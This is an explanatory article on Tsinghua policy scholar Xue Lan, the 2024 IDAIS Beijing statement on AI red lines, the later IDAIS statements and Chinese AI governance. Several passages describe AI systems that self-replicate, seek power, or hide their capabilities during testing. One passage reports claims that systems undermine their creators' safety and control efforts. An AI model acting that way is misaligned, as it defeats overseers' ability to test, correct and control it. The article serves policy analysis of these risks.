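# Xue Lan and the Beijing statement on AI red lines

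## What Xue Lan signed in Beijing in March 2024

Xue Lan (薛澜) is a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, lists him as dean of both Schwarzman College and the university's Institute for AI International Governance. He also advises the Chinese government and chairs its expert committee on AI governance. In March 2024, he and 23 other people signed a statement that named five things no AI system should do or be able to do.

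The statement concerns two dangers that may come from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. One is misuse, where people use a model to do harm. The other is loss of control, where people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. In this debate, a red line is a behaviour or capability that no AI system should have, whatever the benefits. Red lines are therefore stricter than most regulation, which weighs benefits against risks.

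### The meeting

The Beijing statement came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists and governance scholars agree on joint statements. Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. More than 20 scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, according to Tsinghua AIR, the AI research institute Zhang founded at Tsinghua University. In their joint statement, IDAIS (2023) urged mandatory registration and third-party audits for advanced models, and immediate shutdown procedures for unsafe ones. Xue did not sign that statement.

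Xue joined the dialogues at their second meeting, on 10 and 11 March 2024, at the Aman Summer Palace in Beijing. The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute, hosted the meeting with the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. The forum was then a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI and, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, became independent later that year.

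IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, most of them scientists. Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang signed again, and so did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, and three leaders of BAAI. Xue was part of a smaller group of governance scholars, with Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, and Robert Trager of Oxford. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs, was the only prominent former official. The signatories from industry were Zhang Peng, founder and chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance; and the head of a smaller firm, RealAI. No one from a leading American AI company signed.

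The two best-known company names were something of a surprise. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from an organisation that follows Chinese AI safety work, pointed out that neither Zhang Peng nor Li Hang had previously voiced major concern about frontier AI. (The newsletter also counted UK government officials among the signatories, but the list has none.)

The participants spent the first day on technical and governance discussions and on the statement. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". This account comes from the event's organisers and doesn't name the officials or their ministries,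 so it is hard to know how much the enthusiasm meant. It does establish that the proposal reached people in government within a day of its drafting.

### The five red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is short. Its Chinese title, which translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", does not mention red lines. The statement opens with a warning that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and a reminder that scientists and governments worked together during the Cold War to avert nuclear catastrophe. It then lists the red lines. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and promised to extend it at later meetings.

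**Autonomous replication or improvement.** AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without "explicit human approval and assistance". Copying means making exact duplicates, for example on a rented server the developer doesn't know about. Improvement also covers building a new AI system that is at least as capable as the old one.

The second red line, on power seeking, forbids actions by which an AI system would "unduly increase its power and influence". An AI agent that gave itself administrator rights it did not need for its task would plausibly violate it. The signatories did not define "unduly".

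**Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". A model would do so by getting someone to a design they could not have reached alone, but not by repeating what is already in a textbook. The same sentence also rules out violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions, though the wording is loose because those treaties bind states, not software.

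**Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Because the red line is limited to autonomous attacks, it doesn't cover a criminal who has a model write malicious code and then runs the attack by hand, however large the damage.

**Deception.** This line is also narrower than its name. It forbids a system from being able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or how able it is to cross one of the other four lines. A chatbot that lies to a customer does not cross it. The line protects the other four because tests for replication, power seeking, weapons and cyberattacks reveal very little if a model can appear weak or harmless whenever someone tests it.

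The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid systems from being "able to" do these things, which is a ban on capability. The line on power seeking forbids conduct, and the one on weapons forbids helping people develop them. Someone checking compliance can look for conduct in the records of what a system did, but a capability may stay hidden until someone tests for it, so a developer could be over a line without any incident. The text also doesn't specify whether a model is "able" to mount a cyberattack if it has the skill but its safeguards make it refuse.

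The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The five red lines cover malicious use and loss of control, but not systemic risks.

### An AI that writes its own successor

The first red line is the hardest to apply. For example, does an AI model cross the line if it writes most of the code for its company's next, more capable model?

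The line certainly covers this kind of activity, since the successor is a new, more capable AI system. Whether the line permits it then depends on "explicit human approval and assistance", and both are required. If engineers choose the research direction, correct the model's code and decide when to start training, they provide both, and the line permits the work. If instead the model plans the work, writes and tests the code and prepares the training run, and a manager clicks "approve" at the end, there is approval, but the click is hard to call assistance. Read literally, the line forbids this arrangement.

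Because the line forbids an ability, whether a model crosses it depends on whether the model could have managed without people, even if people did take part. Two companies might both have engineers review every change, yet the engineers' contributions could be necessary at one and a formality at the other. The share of code that an AI writes is therefore a weak measure by itself. A better measure would be how far the work gets without people, but the statement gives no numerical limit for this.

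### The enforcement plan

The second half of the statement is a plan for keeping AI systems from crossing the red lines. Under its first proposal, governments should "immediately" require developers to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would let governments see which advanced systems exist within their borders and stop dangerous ones from being distributed or operated.

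National registers would not help much if developers could move to a country with weaker rules, so the signatories proposed tying access to global markets to each country's regulations. Regulators in each country would adopt globally aligned requirements, and international auditors would check whether the country's regulations, rather than individual models, met the standard. A country that let its developers skip the tests would put its whole AI industry's exports at risk. The plan also includes multilateral institutions with enforcement powers to govern artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across most tasks) and share its benefits broadly.

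Under the Beijing statement, developers would have to show convincingly that a model will not cross a red line, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Regulators would not have to show that the model is dangerous. The statement also calls on AI developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

That last figure was higher than some signers themselves proposed. Concordia AI reported that Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, argued within weeks for "at least 10 or 15%", and that Zhang Ya-Qin also proposed less than a third. Signing a joint statement is evidence that someone accepts its general direction, but weaker evidence that he would defend each item on its own. That is a reason to look separately at what Xue said in his own name in the weeks after the meeting.

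The statement has no legal force, and the signatories made no promises on behalf of their employers. Concordia AI noted that Zhipu AI and ByteDance did not commit to any concrete safety measure when Zhang Peng and Li Hang signed.

### Vague lines, and lines that AI may have crossed

The main objection to the red lines is that they have no thresholds. The statement doesn't specify how much help with a weapon is "substantial" or how large a loss must be to count as "serious", so two laboratories could test the same model, reach opposite verdicts and both cite the text in support. A stronger form of the objection is that, on a strict reading, AI systems may already have crossed some of the lines, and a prohibition has little force if everyone has broken it without consequence.

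The complaint about thresholds has a fairly good reply. The signatories knew that the lines were not yet measurable, and called for methods to measure them before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them. Some of that work has since happened. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the next meeting six months later, proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below them would need only limited testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets out red lines and early-warning indicators. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), the framework covers cyberoffence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled autonomous AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion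 between systems. The laboratory then evaluated 18 leading models against them. Power seeking is the only one of the five Beijing lines without its own heading. Still, these are one laboratory's thresholds, and the Beijing plan depends on requirements that countries share.

The sharper version is harder to answer, and some of the best evidence for it comes from IDAIS itself. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full statement from the London meeting of April 2026. The participants wrote that some frontier systems can now execute offensive cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks, and that frontier systems can find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. The Beijing line forbids the ability to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously. The London participants did not say that any system had crossed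 it, and much of their concern was with people who use AI to attack, which the Beijing wording leaves out. But a system with those skills, acting as an agent, is at least close to crossing the line.

The evidence on weapons is more mixed. The London statement says frontier AI systems outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and writing experimental protocols. It cites controlled studies in which AI gave "substantial virology uplift in protocol generation" compared with the internet alone. The word "substantial" is close to the wording of the Beijing text, but writing a protocol is not the same as designing a weapon. The London statement makes a more modest claim about practical laboratory work, which is that as of mid-2025, AI could assist non-experts with some of the steps.

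Participants in the July 2025 Shanghai meeting said that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". This finding is serious, but it does not quite meet the Beijing definition of deception, which requires a system to be able to consistently mislead people about the other four red lines.

So the objection is a serious one, at least for cyberattacks. The Beijing plan relied on having the measurements ready before the capabilities arrived, and in cyber security the capabilities arrived first. The London recommendations reflect this. In 2024 the position was that no AI system should be able to mount such attacks. By 2026 IDAIS was recommending that systems with advanced attack capabilities be tested before release, delayed where necessary, and given first to vetted defenders so that they could repair weaknesses,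 and that other users' identities be checked. These measures are more practical than a ban, but they are also a retreat from one, and the London text does not use the phrase "red line".

### The later statements

Xue is also listed as a signatory of the statement from the third meeting, held in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024. Participants there called AI safety a "global public good" and urged states to cooperate on it separately from their competition over AI capabilities. Of the IDAIS statements, the Venice statement builds most directly on Beijing. Under its proposals, developers would have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in the IDAIS-Beijing consensus statement". For models above a set level of capability, they would have to submit a safety case, meaning a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific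 community that the design is safe, and independent auditors would check it. IDAIS also proposed an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together, and research into ways for states to verify one another's claims.

Xue also signed the fourth statement, in Shanghai in July 2025. IDAIS lists him as a signatory, as does Concordia AI, whose chief executive took part in the meeting. The statement deals with deception by AI systems and the risk that they escape human control. The participants called for safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and global, verifiable red lines for how AI systems behave. As in Beijing, they presented the result to senior Chinese officials.

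It is unclear whether Xue signed the fifth statement. The meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, was about the spread of AI-enabled cyberattack and biological capabilities to criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. The participants said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordinating the response. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a report from Yao's institute at the university, names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories but does not mention Xue.

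## What Xue Lan himself says about AI risk and regulation

Eight days after the Beijing meeting ended, Xue set out his own position in an interview with China Newsweek, a magazine of the state-owned China News Service. According to Concordia AI's summary, he divided AI risks into two levels. In his view, extreme risks such as loss of control need rules that all countries share, because every country has an obvious interest in avoiding them, while the ordinary risks of using AI in society can be left to each country.

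Xue's model for the shared rules was civil aviation, where countries agree on minimum safety standards because aircraft cross borders. He usually calls such a minimum a "bottom line" (dixian, 底线). The term is more diplomatic than "red line" because countries with very different privacy or speech laws can share a bottom line without agreeing on anything else.

In the same interview he called for banning military uses of AI, taking measures against misuse by extremist organisations, and keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI) from escaping human control. The military ban goes well beyond the Beijing statement, which covers weapons of mass destruction and autonomous cyberattacks but not, for example, AI that picks targets for ordinary artillery. Concordia AI thought his remarks that month were probably his strongest public statements on AI safety up to then.

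He also supports open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He explained why at a Beijing roundtable in March 2024 with two other signatories, Zhang Hongjiang and Li Hang. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates the discussion for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Xue compared AI research to basic science, where researchers publish openly and companies compete later on products. Asked about safety, he said that people who intend harm will find a way whether a model is open or closed. He thought a system that stops anyone from abusing technology matters more, and he wanted regulators to supervise closed models too.

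This answer is weaker than it looks. The worry is that open models make harm easier and can't be recalled once thousands of people have copied them. Xue made part of this counterargument himself that same month at the China Development Forum, a state-run conference for officials and foreign executives. According to the session record, the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), he pointed out that guarding against AI misuse costs much more than misusing AI. That is a reason for caution about releasing the most dangerous models, even if open source is generally good for research.

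According to the same record, Zhang Ya-Qin, who sat on the panel with Xue, told the audience about the Beijing statement and urged countries to cooperate on its red lines. The summary of Xue's remarks lists five challenges and five remedies, but not the red lines.

### Agile governance

One of those five remedies was agile governance, the approach to regulation for which Xue is best known. It is meant to address what scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the rules for it. He described its three elements to a panel on existential risk convened by US Senator Bernie Sanders on Capitol Hill on 30 April 2026. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, includes the transcript.

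The first element is speed. Regulators normally review all the evidence, try to close every gap, and consult experts and the affected companies before they publish a rule. In *Agile Governance*, a June 2026 episode of the Sinica podcast, Xue told Kaiser Kuo that the technology has already changed by the end of this process, since new frontier models now appear every few months or even weeks. He would rather regulators issue an incomplete rule early and revise it often.

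Xue also thinks government and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on the risks together. His remarks at the China Development Forum explain why. Companies don't know what worries the government most, and the government doesn't know what the technology might do, so the two sides sometimes share what he called a "common ignorance" (共同无知), and neither can write a good rule alone.

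The last element concerns penalties. Regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge may work, "except for clear danger to public interests".

### Agile rules and proof of safety

The Beijing statement takes a stricter approach, with registration, audits and proof of safety in advance.

Registration fits agile governance fairly well. A government could set a rough threshold of computing power today, require developers to register every model above it, and move the threshold next year. The other two demands fit less well. A regulator who works as a company's partner relies on what the company discloses, whereas auditors are there because the disclosures may be wrong. Leaving gaps in a rule is sensible only if people can repair the damage. Regulators can later close a gap in a rule on labelling AI-generated video without much harm, but they might not get a second chance to fix the rules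 on loss of control.

The exception for "clear danger to public interests" doesn't solve this, even though crossing a red line would surely count as such a danger. The exception affects how hard to punish a violation after it happens, while the Beijing plan puts the check before the violation. And if a model hides what it can do, the danger may become clear only when it is too late to prevent.

Xue's two levels of risk offer a better way to reconcile the positions. Agile governance could apply to ordinary risks, and extreme risks could fall under rules like those in aviation, where regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. This would be coherent, but Xue has not clearly divided the risks this way. He presented agile governance to Sanders as part of China's overall approach, at an event about existential risk. In an April 2024 speech translated by Geopolitechs (2024), he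 cited aviation and nuclear power as models of industry self-regulation, which is nearly the opposite of outside certification. He has signed the demand that developers prove their models safe, but he did not repeat it in his answers to Sanders or in the interview and essay he published later in 2026.

A further difficulty is that the Chinese government's own 2021 crackdown on technology companies and several other industries was neither light nor predictable. The China Project's *Red New Deal or Raw New Deal?* (2021) counted at least 17 areas in which regulators were intervening at once, and asked whether the interventions followed a common plan or whether the mechanisms were too opaque to tell. The China specialist Adam Segal argued on *China's Tech Crackdown*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, that the new regulations were a way to exert party control.

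Kuo's podcast presented the crackdown as either a failure of the model or "agility of a different kind". The second description is hard to defend by Xue's own definition, because the regulators moved fast but did not act much like partners or start with nudges. Even if the companies posed a clear danger to the public, as a defender could say, an exception broad enough to cover 17 areas at once would leave little of the rule. Xue has at least acknowledged that predictability matters. In the April 2024 speech, which was not about the crackdown, he listed a "predictable" governance framework among the things China still had to work out, and said that worries about unstable capital-market policy were one reason AI investors were short-sighted.

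### What stayed and what changed

Xue's basic view of AI policy predates his concern with extreme risks. In a 2021 interview about China's new ethical norms for AI, on Tsinghua University's *薛澜* page, he described innovation and governance as two wheels that drive AI forward together. He warned that companies that ignore small problems may turn the whole of society against their technology. He used the image of the two wheels again at the 2024 roundtable.

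Xue's concern with extreme risks came later. In the April 2024 speech he recalled that in 2020 some technical experts thought it was too early to discuss governance, and that "we weren't as concerned" about AGI. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed this. By October 2023 he had co-authored a preprint with Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others, which Science published in May 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress". Its abstract, as reproduced in Tsinghua University's School of Public Policy and Management's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024), warns that systems able to act and pursue goals autonomously may bring large-scale social harms and malicious uses. Xue himself said that AGI might arrive much sooner than experts had expected, which made global governance urgent. The preprint came out five months before the Beijing meeting, so his concern can't have originated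 there.

In July 2024 Xue was the lead drafter of a report that treated AI safety as a global public good, something that benefits every country but that each is tempted to leave to others. The Venice statement used the same phrase two months later.

Some of Xue's later remarks sound closer to the Beijing statement than they are. Ji reported in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government "red lines"* that Xue suggested clear red lines for AI applications at the Boao Forum in March 2025. The discussion there was about threats to jobs and data security, and the red lines were for how AI is used, not for what a system is able to do.

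His July 2026 interview with People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, is much closer to the Beijing statement. In Pekingnology's translation, he named three classes of risk, which were malicious use, loss of control and systemic effects on society. He called loss of control the most concerning, and said that it and malicious use had already begun to emerge. He said humanity "must retain ultimate control" over AI systems and must never delegate value judgements to them. He also worried that AI might begin to improve itself continuously without further involvement from human engineers, because nobody could then know how capable it would become. He said that stage "must be avoided".

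This is recognisably the first Beijing red line, though Xue's version is looser. He wants to avoid a stage at which engineers have dropped out of the process, whereas the Beijing line already forbids the ability to get there. Xue also mentioned that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether to pause, but when the interviewer asked if a pause could work, he went back to the danger and did not give an answer. (At the Sanders panel his fellow speaker Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, said that Xue had joined him in backing a statement against building superintelligence. The remark is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Xue's own answers that day did not mention it.)

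In a speech published the same month, *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (Pekingnology, 2026), he argues against technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. His main example is the car, which was a toy for the rich for its first decades and changed society only once there were affordable models, roads, petrol stations, insurance, driving licences and traffic lights. He compares today's language models to early car engines and says AI still lacks institutions such as auditing and certification.

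Most of the speech is about getting AI into wide use, but that doesn't necessarily mean Xue worries less about frontier models. The speech shares a premise with the interview, where he said that society can't simply let the companies that build large models push it along.

### The October 2026 proposals

Xue made his most concrete proposals in an October 2026 essay, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* ("The current state and opportunities of global AI governance") (Xue 2026). He suggested three subjects for the first working groups of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that China initiated: the use of AI to design and synthesise weapons of mass destruction, AI attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of control. These subjects overlap considerably, but not completely, with the Beijing statement.

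| Beijing red line | Xue's proposed working groups |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Not named, but could come under loss of control |
| Power seeking | Not named, but could come under loss of control |
| Assisting weapon development | Kept, with radiological weapons and synthesis named explicitly |
| Cyberattacks | Kept for critical infrastructure, whether or not the AI acts autonomously |
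| Deception | Not named |

The most serious omission from Xue's proposals is deception, because he also wants countries to recognise one another's safety tests. If a model can behave well only while it is being tested, mutual recognition would spread a false result between countries. The proposals are also less binding than red lines, since a working group can study loss of control for years without forbidding anything.

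Xue expects the first round of government talks between the United States and China to prioritize a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of risks from frontier models. He considers this technical enough to avoid politics and useful for building basic trust. It would be far easier to agree on than the Beijing plan's international audits, though it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

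He would divide the remaining work among existing bodies. The United Nations would concentrate on helping countries build capacity, standards organisations and research institutes would handle testing, and the major powers would negotiate the most sensitive issues. He warns that this division will worsen fragmentation unless rules exist for carrying results from one body to another. *人工智能国际治理* (Xue and Zhao, 2024) had already recommended "building connection bodies".

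### Washington and Beijing

Xue's tone varies a good deal with his audience. He told Sanders's panel that the idea of a US-China AI race was inaccurate. He said the real contest was among companies worldwide, and that firms from other countries might lead it in future. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", he said, and he conceded that China's regulatory system still had weaknesses.

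In the October essay, by contrast, Xue writes that China and the United States are the only two countries with a complete AI industry and that competition between great powers is intensifying. He accuses technologically leading countries of presenting a technology blockade as governance. He doesn't name the United States in that passage, but he clearly means it, since he describes export controls and "full-stack" AI exports. He credits Xi Jinping's proposals with setting the direction for global AI governance. In People's Daily he praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and said there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present.

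One reading is that he sincerely holds his views and adapts how he presents them to each audience. Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts him among the "policy entrepreneurs" who took part in the international debate on frontier risks while working within China's domestic priorities, and someone in that position needs to be heard both abroad and at home. His warnings don't change much between audiences. He raised loss of control in China Newsweek, at a Chinese academic conference and in People's Daily, where he had no foreign audience to impress. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes the same point about Chinese experts generally, whose warnings are mostly in Chinese and on local platforms. He doesn't only flatter his domestic audience, either. In April 2024 he told a Chinese audience that many of the country's language models were repackaged foreign open-source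 models, and that the gap with the United States had widened.

The other reading is that he follows the official line. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* review of 2024 records that Premier Li Qiang called human control over AI, Xue's central demand, a red line at Davos that January, two months before the Beijing meeting. The word "safety" can also mean something different in China. Xue told Sanders that Chinese companies had made voluntary safety commitments, but China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) interprets a Chinese safety pledge as a Party-led initiative that puts political security first.

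The first reading explains his warnings better, because he signed the 2023 preprint before Li's speech and has repeatedly raised loss of control. The second explains his praise for Xi and his attacks on American policy, which add nothing to the argument about risk. Both readings can be true, because an adviser who wants Beijing to act on extreme risks has good reason to present the idea as Beijing's own.

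## The case that Xue Lan has influenced Chinese policy, and its limits

An academic's idea usually reaches Chinese law through a ministry. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. A change in the world, such as the release of ChatGPT, creates a problem. The priorities of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party limit the response, and scholars, companies and journalists argue over solutions within those limits. The party and state bureaucracies then write the rules. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

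People outside government can have considerable influence on Chinese policy. Journalists and academics documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery workers, and regulators added protections for workers to a 2021 regulation. The technology company Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a milder name for deepfakes, and the government adopted the term in its 2022 rules. The Tencent case is a good standard for judging claims about Xue's influence, because a specific organisation promoted a specific term before the government used it.

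The case that Xue had similar influence depends on whether he expressed an idea before the government did, whether the government used his words, whether he had access to decision-makers, and whether the idea could have come from someone else. His access is the easiest to establish.

### Access to the leadership

Xue has advised Chinese leaders for more than twenty years. The Politburo, the Communist Party's body of about two dozen top officials, holds study sessions at which experts lecture. According to the Tsinghua SDG Institute, which Xue co-directs, he has lectured at three of these sessions. The 2003 session covered science and technology, including their use against SARS, and the 2011 session covered strategic emerging industries. On 29 November 2019 he lectured on emergency management.

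None of these lectures was about AI, and Xue is not known to have lectured the Politburo on it. Sheehan (2024) reports in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that, as of August 2024, Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, was the only scientist who had led a Politburo session on AI.

A lecturer isn't entirely free to choose what to say, either. *Prof. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University lectures twice at the study sessions* (2011), from the university's School of Public Policy and Management, quotes Xue on his preparations that year. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, organised the session and gave his team plenty of material and guidance. So one of the leaders' own agencies had helped shape the analysis they heard. The school says its advice does not always match the government's views, which may well be true, but this lecture is poor evidence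 for it.

Xue's main channel for influencing AI policy has been the expert committee. The government created it in February 2019 (CGTN, *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, 2019), and Xue was its chair when the South China Morning Post interviewed him that year (Zhang, *Privacy vs social good*). It is unclear whether he still chairs it. An undated Internet Governance Forum profile, *Mr. Lan Xue*, lists him as its director, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that he "was the chair". They also call him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which makes recommendations on domestic AI rules.

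Xue's committee works under the Ministry of Science and Technology, which is not the strongest ministry in this field. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, led the binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and the science ministry did not co-sign them. The committee issued principles and norms, which carried no penalties.

### From the expert committee to Xi Jinping

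The wording of those principles and norms is the best evidence of influence.

On 17 June 2019 the committee published eight governance principles, the last being agile governance. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders the fifth as "secure/safe and controllable", under which AI systems should be more transparent, explainable and reliable. The 2019 text does not require humans to stay in control of AI at all times.

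The committee added that requirement in its Ethical Norms of 25 September 2021. CSET's English version, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), reads "Ensure that AI is always under human control."

Two years later the clause appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In the ministry's official English text, organisations that develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The wording differs slightly from the 2021 version because of translation. In Chinese, the Norms and the Initiative contain the same sixteen characters, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下.

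The Initiative shares other passages with the expert committee's documents. Some match the 2019 principles almost word for word. The committee issued those principles in Chinese under its formal name, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee (2019).

| Passage | 2019 principles | 2021 Norms | 2023 Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Absent | Present | Same words as 2021 |
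| Agile governance | Eighth principle | Article 5 | Present |
| AI that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust | Four terms | The same four and two more | The four terms of 2019, in the same order |
| Sentence against stealing, altering or leaking personal data | Present | Reworded | Same as 2019 except for the word "any" |
| Stages of development at which to prevent bias | Five | Two | The five of 2019, in the same order |

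Whoever drafted the Initiative very probably worked from the committee's texts, or from another official paper that had already copied them. Different people might independently write a similar phrase about human control, but they are unlikely to list the same five items in the same order.

By 2026 the clause was a standard part of Chinese diplomacy. In its account of the November talks between Xi and Donald Trump in Shenzhen, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary described a narrower agreement between the two leaders, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

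English versions can make the wording look more constant than it is. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026) used the formula in its headline. In the Chinese account from Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi called more loosely for people to maintain control over AI technology (要保持人类对人工智能技术的管控), without the word "always".

The documents of 2019, 2021 and 2023 came before Xue signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, so they are evidence of his influence as an adviser but not of any influence his signature had. The Shenzhen talks came later, but the Chinese side was repeating a principle that Xi had endorsed in 2023. The officials who heard about the red lines in March 2024 may have passed them on, but the clause isn't evidence that they did.

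### How much of this was Xue

The clause is evidence about the committee as a whole, of which Xue was the most senior member. Nobody has publicly identified who wrote it. Zeng Yi, another member, has warned the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and he is at least as likely as Xue to have wanted the clause.

Part of the idea also came from China's senior leaders. In a 2018 speech, before the committee existed, Xi said that China must ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable, and the committee repeated this in the preamble to its 2019 principles. Sheehan thinks that when senior leaders used the phrase, they mostly meant national security and state control over AI. If so, the committee's contribution was to turn it into a demand for human control.

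Even that may give the committee too much credit. Sheehan takes the 2021 clause as the first hint that concerns about frontier AI safety were entering Chinese policy. But the sentence before it lists people's rights to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with AI and to stop an AI system at any time. The first two are consumer rights, and only the last has much to do with loss of control. Xue has said that AGI was not a great concern in 2020. Xi's Initiative directs the clause at developers, which is closer to what the IDAIS signatories want. Its wording seems to have come from the committee, but probably took on some of its present meaning after ChatGPT was released.

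Agile governance is stronger evidence of Xue's personal influence, because it is closely associated with him. His committee adopted it within months of being set up, and Xi's Initiative calls for countries to implement it. But it is the part of his thinking that fits the Beijing statement least well.

### The founding of CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues argue that Xue and several others have been influential, mainly citing CnAISDA, the network that serves as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

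Britain and the United States announced the first two such institutes at the Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023. At BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists said they would like China to have one. Over the next few months, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be bidding for the role. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and a slide in his September speech at the United Nations mentioned a national network.

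An international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten members, and China was not one of them. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that this was at least partly because China had no such institute.

The solution was to include nearly everyone, so CnAISDA has eight member institutions, among them Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue's institute hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that Xue introduced the network there as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, and Yao gave the keynote. The network's listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

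A document from the launch is the closest thing to a textual trace of the Beijing statement itself. It calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", as well as early-warning thresholds for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. It also wants the international community to know about the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating. The red lines and the last demand are in the Beijing statement, and the thresholds are in the Venice statement. (The Chinese version of the document asks for early warnings but does not mention thresholds.)

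This overlap is unsurprising, since Xue and Yao signed both statements and then presented CnAISDA in Paris. It shows that signatories carried their ideas into an organisation that claims government backing, but not that the government has adopted those ideas.

It is hard to tell how much backing CnAISDA has. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, wrote that it had government support, but Concordia AI noted soon after the launch that no government representative had yet endorsed it publicly. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs, whose author attended side events in Paris, called it a loose network without a secretariat or executive body and questioned whether it would matter without authority and resources.

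Singer and colleagues nevertheless judge that the CnAISDA group "may be influencing the thinking of China's leadership". Their main evidence is the Politburo's study session on AI in April 2025, two months after the launch. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues also cite a March 2025 remark by China's ambassador in Washington that AI could open Pandora's box.

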